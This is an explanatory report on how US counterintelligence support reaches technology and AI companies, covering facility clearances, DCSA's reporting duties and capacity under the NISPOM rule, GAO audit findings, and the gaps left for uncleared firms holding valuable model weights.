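# Counterintelligence support for technology companies without security clearances

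## What counterintelligence support is and why it depends on a security clearance

Counterintelligence is the work of detecting, understanding and stopping spying, recruitment and theft by foreign intelligence services and people acting for them. Counterintelligence support is the help a government gives a company with this work, from a general warning about foreign recruiters to a criminal investigation. In the United States, how much support a company gets, and whether it has to ask for it, depends largely on whether the company holds a facility clearance. This is the government's finding that a company, at a given site, is eligible for access to classified information.

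A company with a facility clearance, known as a cleared contractor, usually deals with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department. The company must report suspicious approaches to DCSA, which supplies it with information about threats. An uncleared company has no such agency, whatever the strategic value of its technology, but it can call the local FBI office and join voluntary programmes. Much of the AI industry is in this position. Hiring people with a security background does not change it, because any personal clearances they hold do not give the company a facility clearance.

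### Counterintelligence, cybersecurity and corporate security

*Executive Order 12333* (1981), the basic charter of the US intelligence agencies, defines counterintelligence as gathering information and acting to "identify, deceive, exploit, disrupt, or protect against" espionage, sabotage and similar activity on behalf of foreign powers, organisations or persons. The definition also covers assassination and international terrorism, which matter little here. Whether a stolen password, a bribed engineer or a bugged meeting room is a counterintelligence matter depends on whom the person responsible is working for. A company can identify an approach and protect itself, but feeding false information to a foreign service, or letting a recruitment attempt continue in order to learn who directs it, is a job for the government.

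Cybersecurity protects computers, networks and accounts from intruders of every kind. In October 2026, *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) described a campaign that the security firm Proofpoint had traced to a China-aligned group, TA419. The group impersonated officials and an employee of the AI company Anthropic in emails meant to get it into the cloud accounts of AI policy experts at American think tanks and universities and in the legal sector. Blocking those emails and resetting passwords is cybersecurity, while counterintelligence involves working out why the group wanted these particular people and whom it will try next.

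A counterintelligence case may not involve a computer at all. According to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, an engineer in Google's AI division described meeting a woman at a gym in New York. She claimed to come from a small town near the one where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. Something about it bothered him, so he told Google's security team, and he later heard that she was most likely a spy. *Secure Innovation*, guidance for start-ups that the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center published with its partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists cyber intrusion as one of seven routes to a company's assets. The other six are insiders, physical access, international travel, investment, operations under foreign law, and suppliers.

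Corporate security is the ordinary protection of a firm's people, premises and property through measures such as badges, guards, background checks and internal inquiries. A salesman who copies the customer list before leaving for a rival is a corporate security problem, and becomes a counterintelligence problem only if someone foreign is behind the rival.

That "unless" causes most of the practical difficulty, and the best-known AI case shows how hard it can be to tell whether it applies. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in 2022 and 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During the same period, Ding was discussing a senior post at one Chinese company and founding another. In January 2026, a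 federal jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which also requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents.

Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a federal judge threw out the espionage convictions in August, seven months after the verdict. The judge upheld the theft counts but ruled that the evidence did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing the remaining convictions, and the State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. An FBI investigation and an 11-day trial therefore proved the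 theft but not the foreign government's part in it. A company's security team has far less evidence when it first discovers the uploads, which is a large part of why companies want the government's help.

### The services that make up the support

The term "counterintelligence support" covers at least six services. A company may have some of them without the others, so two companies that both have counterintelligence support can be getting very different help.

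| Service | What the government provides | What a company can manage alone |
|---|---|---|
| Threat information | Warnings about which technologies, sites or people a foreign service is pursuing, and how | Press reports, commercial research and its own incidents |
| Briefings | Sessions in which officials explain the threat to executives, security staff or employees about to travel | General training from consultants, without access to current government cases |
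| A named contact | An official who knows the company and takes its calls | A published telephone number or web form |
| Follow-up of reports | An assessment of a suspicious approach that the company has reported, and an answer | Its own inquiry, which cannot draw on what other companies have reported |
| Help with vetting | Checks on an employee or applicant that draw on government records | Commercial background checks and references |
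| Investigation | An inquiry by officers with legal powers, such as search and arrest | An internal inquiry, dismissal, a civil lawsuit |

Follow-up is separate from investigation, and a company can get one without the other. The FBI may open a case based on a company's report and tell the company nothing further for months. This may be proper for the government, but to the company it looks as if the report vanished. DiMolfetta (2026) reported roughly this sort of complaint in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*. Military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives call the help one-sided.

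David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, would add security assessments and advice on foreign investors to the list. Both are useful, but private firms sell versions of them. The table lists the six services for which the government's knowledge or legal powers are hardest to replace.

### Why support follows classified information

Until 1993, various federal agencies ran separate programmes for protecting secrets in industry. On 6 January of that year, President George H. W. Bush signed *Executive Order 12829* (1993), which replaced them with a single National Industrial Security Program (NISP). Its purpose, stated in the order's first section, is to safeguard classified information that the government releases to its contractors, licensees and grantees. Some of the work the government hires companies to do requires secrets, which need equivalent protection in a contractor's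 office and in a government one. The order therefore put the Secretary of Defense in charge of inspecting companies that need access to classified information and deciding which are eligible for it.

Every part of this programme depends on a contract, licence or grant that requires access to classified information. A company that invents something important with its own money and sells it commercially therefore never enters the programme. The preamble's mention of preserving the nation's "economic and technological interests" reads more like a promise to spare industry needless paperwork than a wider mission, because it follows a complaint about redundant and overlapping requirements, and the operative sections contain no provisions for protecting unclassified technology.

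In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith told the House Intelligence Committee in 2026 that much of the most sensitive American technology used to sit in government laboratories, military facilities, classified programmes and a fairly bounded set of defence companies. Protecting classified information therefore protected much of what foreign services most wanted, and nobody needed a second test for strategic value.

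DCSA is much younger than the programme it runs. According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by the congressional watchdog, the Defense Department formed the agency in 2019 by merging three bodies:

- the Defense Security Service, which oversaw cleared contractors;
- the National Background Investigations Bureau of the Office of Personnel Management, which investigated people who needed clearances;
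- the Defense Department's own Consolidated Adjudications Facility, which decided whether those people should have them.

(GAO gives a slightly different name for the second body.) The merger combined the oversight of companies and the vetting of individuals in one agency. Although the new agency has "Counterintelligence" in its name, companies still enter its industrial security programme, the NISP, through classified work.

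The second reason support is tied to clearances is that the most useful warnings are often classified, which would remain true even if Congress rewrote the programme. A warning that names a recruiter, or describes exactly what a foreign service has asked its agents to obtain, may reveal how the United States found out, and Executive Order 12333 requires the Director of National Intelligence to protect sources and methods from disclosure. A cleared contractor has staff who may lawfully hear such a warning if they need to know it, but an uncleared company ordinarily has none. Officials then have to remove details until the warning is safe to share, arrange special access for someone, or withhold it.

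The government is still allowed to help an uncleared company, and it often does. But such a company lacks a standing relationship with the government, with duties on both sides, before anything goes wrong.

### Which agency does what

DCSA administers the NISP for the Defense Department and 35 other agencies, covering an estimated 90 to 95 percent of classified federal contracts, according to GAO. DCSA field staff inspect cleared contractors and receive their reports of suspicious contacts.

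The FBI coordinates counterintelligence inside the United States under Executive Order 12333, and it investigates espionage and trade secret theft. Its authority does not depend on whether the victim has a clearance, so it is the natural first contact for a company without one.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, coordinates this work across the government and writes the national counterintelligence strategy. Its mission includes outreach to universities and the private sector, and a company is most likely to encounter the center through its published guidance and training.

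The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence, which is information from foreign communications and other electronic signals. It may be the first to learn that a foreign intelligence service has targeted a particular American company. The NSA also has a cybersecurity arm.

### Why the line matters now

Commercial companies build the most capable AI models, largely with private money, and sell access to the public. The same is true of much of the work on advanced chips, quantum computing and commercial space systems. A foreign intelligence service that wants this technology has to go to the companies. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under President George W. Bush, told the House committee in July 2026 that an officer of China's Ministry of State Security would today be looking at the companies that make frontier models. At the same hearing, covered in Defense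 One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), the former national security adviser H. R. McMaster said that counterintelligence had fallen well behind, partly because the campaign against terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away. McMaster's claim is a judgement, and it came from a panel of witnesses who wanted more done.

The government can also base counterintelligence support on a technology instead of on classification. Recent executive orders on quantum computing, for example, directed the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect American quantum research from foreign spying. According to Defense One, as of July 2026 the White House had told national security agencies to help safeguard advanced AI but had not set up an equivalent framework for it.

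Ding's conviction for stealing Google's secrets, which stands pending appeal, is the strongest public evidence of how serious the threat to AI companies is. The evidence in two other cases is weaker. Prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications and is not charged with acting for a foreign government, though Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, notes a Justice Department allegation of contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. US officials believe that a woman with whom Jensen Huang had an affair while chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia was working for Chinese intelligence. China denies it, Huang has told Congress that he does not believe it, and, according to Ma, Nvidia's board does not think that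 any company secrets were compromised.

Much of the rest is anonymous testimony. The engineer at the gym was not named, though a second person confirmed his account to the Times. In the same investigation, a member of Google's security team estimated that suspected "honey traps", approaches that use romance or sex as bait, had nearly doubled in a year. IANS gives no starting figure, and the cases were only suspected. Companies have commercial reasons to keep such incidents quiet, and agencies classify what they know, so the public record could overstate or understate how often this happens. DCSA publishes a yearly count of foreign attempts to obtain sensitive information and technology from cleared industry, but the count excludes approaches to uncleared companies.

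## What a cleared contractor receives from DCSA and what it owes in return

DCSA compiles its yearly count from reports that cleared contractors must file. Filing them is part of an exchange in which the contractor appoints a security officer, trains its staff, admits inspectors and tells the government about suspicious approaches, and DCSA provides threat information, advice and a point of contact. A federal regulation sets out the contractor's duties, and a contractor that neglects them can lose its classified work. Little of DCSA's support has the same legal basis, so what a company gets depends on how many staff DCSA has and how highly they prioritize the company.

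### The facility security officer and required training

The regulation is 32 CFR Part 117, known as the NISPOM rule after its title, the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual. A contractor's main link to DCSA is its facility security officer, the employee who runs its security programme. Section 117.8 of the rule, *Reporting requirements*, requires the company to have procedures that make cleared employees aware of what they must report to this officer. An engineer contacted by an unusually persistent recruiter therefore has one person to tell. The officer then decides whether the government needs to know and which agency to tell.

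In a small company, the owner may also be the security officer. GAO held 12 focus groups with DCSA field staff in the spring of 2025, and one participant recalled an owner in that position who said, "I don't have time for this. I'm an engineer". Participants in seven of the groups called the quality of a company's security staff a key risk factor. One said a really good programme could fall apart within a year because those staff had changed.

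DCSA offers online courses for security officers at sites with and without classified material. Employees need initial security training, refresher training and insider threat briefings. DCSA inspectors treat gaps in any of these, or in the officer's own training, as non-compliance with the rule. Such gaps made up 204 of the 1,032 weaknesses found by inspectors and still unfixed in September 2025. Contractor staff completed 338,136 NISP-related courses in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), or about 27 for each cleared facility. Someone who took five courses is counted five times.

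Each contractor must also run an insider threat programme to reduce the chance that an employee with access will do harm, knowingly or not. Participants in six of GAO's focus groups said that many of these programmes work poorly. One participant had asked a five-person company about its programme and was told, "Well, we look at each other and that's it". A company that small may not be able to do much more.

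### What the contractor must report, and to whom

Section 117.8 has separate reporting duties for different kinds of event. It calls the recipient of most reports the "CSA", short for cognizant security agency, which for most contractors means DCSA in practice. These are the duties that matter most for counterintelligence:

| What the contractor learns of | Who receives the report | Timing in the rule |
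|---|---|---|
| Actual, probable or possible espionage, sabotage, terrorism or subversive activity at any of its locations | The nearest FBI field office, in writing, with a copy to DCSA | Promptly |
| Suspicious contacts with cleared employees, and attempts to get unauthorised access to the cleared facility | DCSA | None stated |
| Adverse information about a cleared employee | DCSA | None stated |
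| Loss, compromise or suspected compromise of classified information | DCSA | Inquiry immediately, initial report promptly, final report after the investigation |
| Talks that may reasonably lead to foreign ownership or control | DCSA, in writing | On entering the talks |
| A cyber incident on a system approved for classified information | The Defense Department's designated security office | Immediately |
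| A cyber incident on an unclassified system | Whoever the contract names | As the contract requires |

A cleared contractor must report suspicious contacts, including attempts by anyone, "regardless of nationality", to obtain classified information without authority. An attempt by an American consultant must be reported just as one by a foreign diplomat would be. The contractor must also report elicitation, which means drawing information out of a cleared employee, often through ordinary-looking conversation, and any contact suggesting that a foreign intelligence service may be trying to exploit a cleared employee. The duty applies even if the employee disclosed nothing.

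This duty applies to cleared employees and the cleared facility, which leaves a gap that matters for companies with large commercial businesses. If a stranger approaches an uncleared employee of a cleared contractor about an unclassified product, the suspicious contacts paragraph does not clearly apply. The FBI paragraph may still apply, because it covers possible espionage at any of the contractor's locations and does not mention clearances.

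The two duties overlap, and section 117.8 gives no test for when a suspicious contact becomes "possible" espionage. A contractor that reports to the FBI must send DCSA a copy, but the section does not require it to send the FBI a copy of an ordinary suspicious contact report. A security officer in doubt therefore does better to write to both. The officer may telephone the FBI first but must follow up in writing, whatever the FBI decides to do about the call.

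A contractor must report adverse information about an employee even if the employee has since left, but must not report rumour or innuendo. The rule cites a 1967 appeals court decision, *Becker v. Philco*, for the principle that a contractor may not be liable for defamation over reports that the government requires. This protection depends on the duty to report, so a company that volunteers the same information needs some other legal protection.

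When classified information may have leaked, the contractor first conducts its own inquiry. If the inquiry confirms a loss, compromise or suspected compromise, the contractor sends DCSA an initial report, and later a final report that names those primarily responsible and describes what the contractor has done to prevent a recurrence. A report of a cyber incident on a classified system must describe the attacker's technique, include a sample of the malicious software if the contractor has isolated one, and summarise any Defense Department information at risk. The department can then ask for access to the contractor's equipment for forensic analysis.

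A contractor that ignores these obligations risks losing business. DCSA inspects each facility and rates it on a five-step scale from superior to unsatisfactory. If a contractor does not fix a serious problem, DCSA can invalidate its clearance, which bars it from new classified contracts and material, and can then revoke the clearance. Some contractors still do not fully comply. In September 2025, 137 of the open weaknesses concerned reporting, a category that includes failures to report suspicious contacts. DCSA could find these weaknesses only at facilities it had reviewed.

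### How DCSA sorts a suspicious contact report

The company's security staff send the report to their industrial security representative, the DCSA official who also inspects the facility. It helps that this official already knows the company, but a company may hesitate to volunteer awkward facts to the person who grades it. Counterintelligence special agents work in the same four regional organisations as the inspectors.

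DCSA then has to judge whether the contact was an attempt to get unauthorised access to sensitive or classified information and technology, or to compromise a cleared employee. For the fiscal year 2018 edition of *Targeting U.S. Technologies*, DCSA counted a report if it thought such an attempt was at least as likely as not. An unwanted sales call would presumably not count, but one from a firm with a record of buying for a foreign military might.

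Officials have given different figures for how many reports remain after this sorting. DCSA director David Cattler said in August 2025 that 3,000 to 4,000 of the previous year's roughly 32,000 reports were serious (ALXnow, *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference*, 2025). In Air University's *Agency protects DOD classified work from adversaries*, another DCSA official cited 30,000 contacts a year and 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports of enemy activity. The agency's annual report for fiscal year 2024 records a little over 2,700 incidents. "Serious", "credible" and "incident" may reflect three different standards, or two of the figures may be imprecise. By these figures, about 8 to 17 percent of contractors' reports are significant.

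The reports that pass go into DCSA's annual threat report, which the wider intelligence community uses in its work. DCSA also works with the FBI to bring about arrests. By pooling reports, it can work out which technologies, companies and individuals are at risk, which no single contractor can do. For example, one odd job application means little to the company that receives it, but DCSA can notice if the same applicant has written to nine companies that make parts for the same radar.

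DCSA manages its oversight of contractors through a web-based database called the National Industrial Security System. GAO's complaints about the database include slow searches, long outages and the lack of a "back" button. The most serious problem for counterintelligence is that officials cannot move its data to classified systems, which limits what they can do with it. An analyst who wants to compare a contractor's record with secret information about a foreign intelligence service has to find another way to combine the two. DCSA plans to spend about $163 million on a replacement and to deploy the last part in fiscal year 2028.

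### What comes back to the contractor

Section 117.8 gives the contractor very few rights. The Defense Department must safeguard what a company tells it about a cyber incident on a classified system. The department can require access to the company's equipment only to find out whether anyone took information created by or for the department and, if so, what they took. When an employee reports a colleague in confidence, the government may keep the employee's identity from that colleague. Nothing in the section requires DCSA to acknowledge a suspicious contact report, assess it within a set time or tell the company the outcome.

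The annual threat report has a firmer basis in a Defense Department instruction, which is an internal order to the department's own agencies. *Targeting U.S. Technologies* (2017), published by the Defense Security Service, the agency that became DCSA, says the instruction called for yearly analyses of suspicious contacts and for sending reports to defence contractors. The previous year's edition adds that the instruction required both classified and unclassified analyses, and that a classified version had come out before the public one. The instruction gives contractors as a group a claim to general analysis, but gives no individual company a right to an answer about its own case.

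DCSA helps a cleared contractor with vetting by investigating the employees who need access to classified information. ALXnow puts the agency's total workload at more than 10,000 new investigations a day. The contractor has to rely on commercial checks for the rest of its workforce.

Most of DCSA's useful day-to-day help is discretionary. Industrial security representatives give informal advice and assistance as part of their job, but they and their regional offices decide how much each company gets. One official told GAO that the vast majority of their visits to industry were not security reviews, and that visits to advise a company or check something on site were "where we are truly managing risk". Another met or at least telephoned the larger and more complex companies every month. Participants in six focus groups said that such regular contact reduces risk, and one mentioned telling companies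 about threats as part of it. DCSA also offers free guides to good practice and runs awareness campaigns, most recently "Your Work is Their Target".

Inspections have follow-up deadlines, but suspicious contact reports do not. After a review with a rating of satisfactory or better, DCSA and the contractor correspond about what the company has done wrong, within 15 days for any vulnerability and within 30 days for lesser findings. GAO's audit does not measure how many companies hear back after reporting a suspicious contact, or how long they wait. A company judging whether cleared contractors are better off would probably want to know this most.

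Contractors also complain about what the government keeps from them. At a public meeting in March 2026, an industry representative on the committee that advises the government on the NISP asked what had happened to a policy on sharing insider threat information. The minutes, NISPPAC (2026), record that the policy had been stuck in development for more than three years. The delay is at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, not DCSA, but it has the same effect on contractors.

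### What DCSA's yearly figures show

DCSA's annual reports cover the fiscal year before the one in their title. The 2025 edition, which DCSA released in January 2026, covers fiscal year 2024. Targeted News Service lists a newer edition dated September 2026. IANS reports that this edition covers fiscal year 2025 and gives its main figures, along with the earlier edition's count of incidents. This section uses ALXnow's figure of 13,000 facilities as the base for both years.

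| | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious contact reports | Over 32,000 | Over 22,000 |
| Incidents DCSA identified | Over 2,700 | About 2,900 |
| Incidents as a share of reports | About 8% | About 13% |
| Reports per facility | About 2.5 | About 1.7 |
| Facilities per incident | About 4.8 | About 4.5 |

Reports fell by nearly a third in a year while incidents rose by about 7 percent. These totals fit three explanations equally well. Contractors may have become better at leaving out irrelevant material, DCSA may have changed what it counts as a report or an incident, or foreign services may have made fewer but more serious attempts.

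Comparisons with older figures need even more caution. DCSA's count of 6,026 suspicious contact reports in fiscal year 2018 includes only those that had passed the even-chance test, while the nearly 24,000 that HSToday gives for fiscal year 2021 includes everything that came in. The two figures therefore do not show that reporting rose fourfold in three years. Totals from 2021 on are at least roughly comparable. They rose to over 26,000 in the 2022 data, according to GovConExec's *DCSA Identifies Electronics, Software, C4 as Most Targeted US Technologies*, and to over 32,000 in fiscal year 2024, before the latest fall.

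The number of reports per facility probably varies very widely around these averages. According to GAO, about 8,000 cleared facilities hold no classified material on site, and some of them are tiny. A large aerospace plant could file dozens of reports in a year when hundreds of small subcontractors file none. A security officer therefore cannot judge from an average of 1.7 whether two reports a year is a good record or a bad one.

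The ratios also cannot show how much spying goes on. They cover only approaches that an employee noticed and the company reported, and DCSA has no means of estimating the rest. A company with no reports may have had no approaches, or its staff may not recognise one. DCSA warned in its 2024 overview of the programme, which GAO cites, that shortages of people and tools create opportunities for adversaries to operate undetected at cleared sites. Comparing the threat to cleared contractors with the threat to AI companies is harder still, because uncleared companies have no duty to report.

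The figures are better at showing which methods get noticed. DCSA (2026) gives these shares of reported attempts for fiscal year 2024:

- 28 percent involved résumés, with applicants using academic and professional hiring to get inside;
- 21 percent involved the exploitation of experts, for example through offers of paid consulting;
- 16 percent involved business activities such as partnerships and supplier relationships.

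Together these ordinary-looking approaches made up about two thirds of the total. Of all incidents, 32 percent came by email, and entities from East Asia and the Pacific were responsible for 43 percent. Aeronautic systems and software were among the most sought-after technologies. DCSA concluded that the front line now includes "the inbox and the HR department", and urged security officers to rewrite their training to match. The announcement of the September 2026 edition, as Targeted News Service reproduces it, mentions expert outreach before employment-related approaches, so the ranking may have changed.

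Résumés may top the list partly because they are the easiest approach to report. A résumé arrives in a company mailbox with a name and a date on it, and human resources can forward it in a minute. A friendly conversation at a conference leaves no such record, and the employee may be embarrassed about it or may never realise what it was. The percentages also cover only attempts, so a method that accounts for 28 percent of them could account for far more or far less of what foreign services obtain.

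### How the arrangement holds up under GAO's audit

GAO's April 2026 audit mainly covered inspections, but it is relevant to counterintelligence support because the same field staff do much of both. DCSA had 479 people working on industrial security in fiscal year 2025, up from 403 a year earlier. Of the 76 new staff, 42 went to headquarters, partly to support the separate task of vetting companies for foreign ownership under a 2019 law. The field staff who visit contractors numbered 329, about 3 percent more than four years earlier.

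DCSA spent $163.2 million on industrial security in fiscal year 2025, or about $13,000 for each of the roughly 12,500 facilities GAO counted. That was up from about $8,200 per facility in fiscal year 2023, though some of the increase paid for early work on the new database. The spending covers inspections, the approval of classified computer systems and administration, among other things, but not training. GAO does not give a separate figure for counterintelligence, so the $13,000 doesn't show what it would cost to give an AI company a briefing and a named contact. DCSA spends far more on vetting individuals, $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year, but its officials say they have little freedom to move that money.

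DCSA reviews facilities much less often than its schedule calls for. Defense Department guidance sets a baseline of one review every 12 months for facilities that hold classified material or have foreign ownership to manage, and one every 18 months for the rest. On that basis, 9,611 facilities were due for a review in fiscal year 2023, and DCSA completed 3,618, or 38 percent. It completed 4,692 in fiscal year 2024 and 4,634 in 2025. If the number due has stayed about the same, the 2025 total is a little under half of it. At that pace, a facility would wait an average of 2.7 years between reviews.

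DCSA officials told GAO that for every year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities. The delay may not fully explain the increase, because DCSA tries to visit the riskiest facilities first, so those that wait longest may well differ in other ways. If anything, though, that order should make the late facilities look safer than average.

GAO held 12 focus groups with 80 field staff from all four DCSA regions, about 24 percent of the regional workforce. In every group, at least one participant said that more staff would reduce risk or that too few staff kept the agency from meeting its requirements. In 11 groups, participants generally said they would choose more staff over a better computer system. Participants in 10 groups said that long gaps between reviews raise risk, and participants in 8 said that inspectors can find some problems only by visiting a site in person.

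These results should be discounted somewhat, because employees have an interest in saying that their agency is understaffed, and GAO credited a theme to a group if even one participant raised it. GAO also put counterintelligence agents in the same groups as the specialists who approve computer systems, or in groups of managers, so the results do not show what counterintelligence agents as a whole think. On staffing, however, the groups agree with DCSA's leadership. The director wrote in a 2023 memorandum that the agency had resources to oversee only 25 to 30 percent of cleared industry as required.

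All 12 groups also criticized the National Access Elsewhere Security Oversight Center, which DCSA set up in 2019 to oversee lower-risk facilities remotely so that field staff could concentrate on the complicated ones. Their criticism matters to any company that expects a clearance to bring close attention. The center handles about 5,000 facilities that have no classified material or classified computer systems on site and no foreign ownership to manage. In June 2025 it had 11 civilian employees and 47 contract staff, or one person for every 86 facilities. Field staff said companies complained to them that the center didn't respond or sent "cookie-cutter responses". The center's leaders agreed that it was understaffed.

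Two cleared contractors can therefore have the same duties under section 117.8 but receive very different service from DCSA. One might talk every month with an official who knows its programmes, while the other gets a form reply from a remote desk. DCSA's priorities explain much of the difference. Participants in ten focus groups said they use critical technology, or an official list of it, to decide whom to see first, and one said the list comes from classified technology priorities. A cleared company whose technology ranks high on the list is likely to see more of DCSA than one that only supplies staff to a government site.

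DCSA has asked for the extra staff it says it needs. The largest option in the 2023 memorandum would have added 436 field posts over several years, more than doubling the field force at the time. By September 2025 the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security, who oversees DCSA, had not adopted any of the options. The Under Secretary's officials told GAO that the memorandum did too little to tie the request to policy requirements, and that they lacked the data to go further. DCSA has turned to cheaper methods. A task force aims to complete 800 to 1,200 remote reviews in fiscal year 2026, up from 100 the year before, and a pilot called Operation Torch would have contractors' own staff do more of the review work. Participants in six focus groups had already complained about the quality of companies' self-inspections, and described some as "pencil whipped", meaning that the boxes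 were ticked without the work being done.

The Defense Department accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, including one to make a plan for the staff shortage. Its officials are considering lengthening the required interval between reviews, which would bring DCSA closer to meeting its schedule without increasing the number of companies it visits.

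## Which companies are covered, partly covered or left out

Many technology companies cannot easily tell whether they have any claim on DCSA's attention. A clearance may cover only one subsidiary or office, and other dealings with the government can look like coverage when they are not. Four questions place most companies:

1. Does the company hold a facility clearance, and if so, for which legal entity and which sites?
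2. Does it handle controlled unclassified information, which is government information that it must by rule protect even though it is not classified?
3. Does it have a defence contract or subcontract, and how much is it worth?
4. Does it belong to a designated critical infrastructure sector, such as energy or communications?

Only companies with a facility clearance get DCSA's support and have the reporting duties that go with it. Companies that answer yes to any of the other questions may face security rules or ownership checks, or get an occasional classified briefing. A company that answers no to all four can still turn to the FBI and the voluntary programmes.

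### Finding out what is cleared

Under the NISPOM rule (eCFR, *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)*, 2020), a clearance belongs to the particular entity that will receive classified information, whether that is a whole corporation or one subsidiary. A company that says it is cleared may therefore mean only part of the business. Anyone checking should ask for the exact legal name on the clearance and a list of the cleared sites.

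The rule treats branch offices and subsidiaries differently. A branch office is another location of the same legal business. If one branch needs access to classified information, the head office must hold a clearance at the same level, and DCSA decides which other branches qualify. A subsidiary is a separate entity, so DCSA processes it separately from its parent and may decide that the parent needs no clearance.

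The government normally uses DD Form 254 to explain what is classified in a contract, so a company that cannot find one for any current contract may have no classified work. The company should also check that its clearance is still in force, because DCSA can end a clearance when the company no longer needs access to classified information.

The term "facility clearance" adds to the confusion because it suggests a building. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025) found that the term confuses companies new to defence work, and recommended replacing it with separate terms for eligibility and access. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, reports a sample of 6,734 companies, but it gathered its data from 105 organisations. Industry groups and security service providers among those 105 represent almost all the other companies.

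It is harder for outsiders to find out whether a company has a clearance. The rule forbids contractors from using their clearances for advertising, and although agencies must keep records of their clearance decisions, it doesn't require them to publish those records. Companies may advertise jobs that require a personal clearance, however, so job advertisements are often the best public clue.

A company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the company must need classified information for a legitimate government purpose, which does not include getting help against foreign spies.

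### What the other three answers bring

Controlled unclassified information covers only information that the government creates or holds, or that a company creates or holds on the government's behalf. It excludes information in a company's own systems that neither came from the government nor was produced for it. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are therefore excluded if a company produced them for its own business, even when a foreign intelligence service wants them.

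A company that handles controlled unclassified information must protect it, and may qualify for the government's cyber programmes for defence suppliers, but this does not bring the company into the NISP. DCSA may assess how a company protects this information only if the company is already in the NISP and has a classified contract that covers the information.

A defence contract gives a company a contracting officer, who handles purchasing, but no counterintelligence contact. If the contract is worth more than $5 million, the company may also face an ownership check under a law that the Defense Department has not yet fully applied.

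Some critical infrastructure companies can receive classified warnings without a facility clearance, through a Department of Homeland Security programme. The Secretary of Homeland Security chooses the people and organisations that take part, so working in a designated sector is not enough to qualify. Approval is not equivalent to a facility clearance, and it does not bring a DCSA representative or a duty to file suspicious contact reports.

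The sectors also fit AI companies poorly. Feith urged Congress to treat large data centres as critical grid infrastructure, because a big AI campus can draw as much as a gigawatt of power and change its demand almost instantly. That would help protect the electricity supply but would do little for a researcher whom a foreign service is trying to recruit.

### Why a clearance stops at the edge of the cleared entity

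The NISPOM rule places its duties on the "contractor", which it defines as the entity that holds the clearance. If a company keeps its classified work in a subsidiary, the subsidiary is the contractor. The parent and any uncleared sister companies do not have to report to DCSA, and DCSA does not inspect them under the NISP.

Even within the cleared entity, the duty to report suspicious contacts covers only cleared employees and the cleared facility. The insider threat programme must cover harm to the company's own information only to the extent that this affects the protection of classified information. An uncleared researcher preparing to copy commercial model weights may therefore fall outside both requirements. The rule allows a corporate family to run a single insider threat programme for all its entities but does not require it.

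The duty to report possible espionage to the FBI reaches further, to branch offices where nobody has a clearance. Suppose an AI company's main corporation holds the clearance, and someone at its uncleared research office appears to be spying for a foreign government. As the rule is worded, the company must report it. If a subsidiary held the clearance and the research office belonged to the parent, the rule would not require a report. A company may choose between these structures for tax or ownership reasons without noticing that the choice also affects which offices the duty covers.

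Classified warnings are similarly limited to cleared staff. A cleared entity must have a senior management official who makes decisions based on classified threat reporting, so at least one executive can lawfully receive a warning. That executive cannot share it with an uncleared head of research. The company also cannot get its research staff cleared just to share warnings with them, because the rule forbids it to build up "a cache of cleared employees" beyond what its contracts require.

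Even cleared staff may receive only the classified information they need to know, and the rule ties that need to work on a classified contract or programme. A warning that a foreign intelligence service is targeting the company's commercial model does not fit this test well. If DCSA has let a parent company go without a clearance, the parent may have formally agreed to be excluded from all classified information given to its subsidiary. Classified warnings given to the subsidiary would then not reach the people who run the larger business.

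None of this prevents the government from helping, but an official has to decide to do so. The rule does not prohibit agencies from giving individuals access to classified information outside the NISP, under other executive orders, or DCSA representatives from offering informal advice about the uncleared side of a company. DCSA (2025) describes its role as daily oversight, advice and assistance to cleared companies, and it already completes far fewer reviews of those companies than its schedule calls for. Its field staff have little reason to spend time on a laboratory that nobody holds them responsible for.

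### The frontier AI company with a classified contract

Job advertisements show Anthropic, a frontier AI company, entering the programme. By February 2025, it was advertising for a *Head of Public Sector Security* to build a security programme that met the NISPOM rule and to guide the facility clearance process. It also advertised for a *Facility Security Officer (FSO)* with at least ten years' experience, offering $220,000 to $340,000. The officer would also support the company's work with government agencies on testing for national security risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

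By August 2026, Anthropic was advertising jobs on its industrial security team, which "owns the company's Facility Security Clearances" and manages classified contracts for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. So at least part of Anthropic is cleared. The advertisements don't show which legal entity holds the clearances, which sites they cover, or whether the main research staff and model weights are in the cleared part.

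For a company like this, the protection required for a model's weights depends on where each copy is held. Anthropic also advertised for a salesperson to coordinate deployments with cleared cloud providers and cleared integrators, the firms that fit a model into a government customer's systems. A copy on a classified system gets the protection of that system. A copy in a commercial data centre is the developer's unclassified property. The NISPOM rule does not require the developer to guard that copy, and DCSA does not inspect it, although a thief who took it would have the same weights as those on the classified system.

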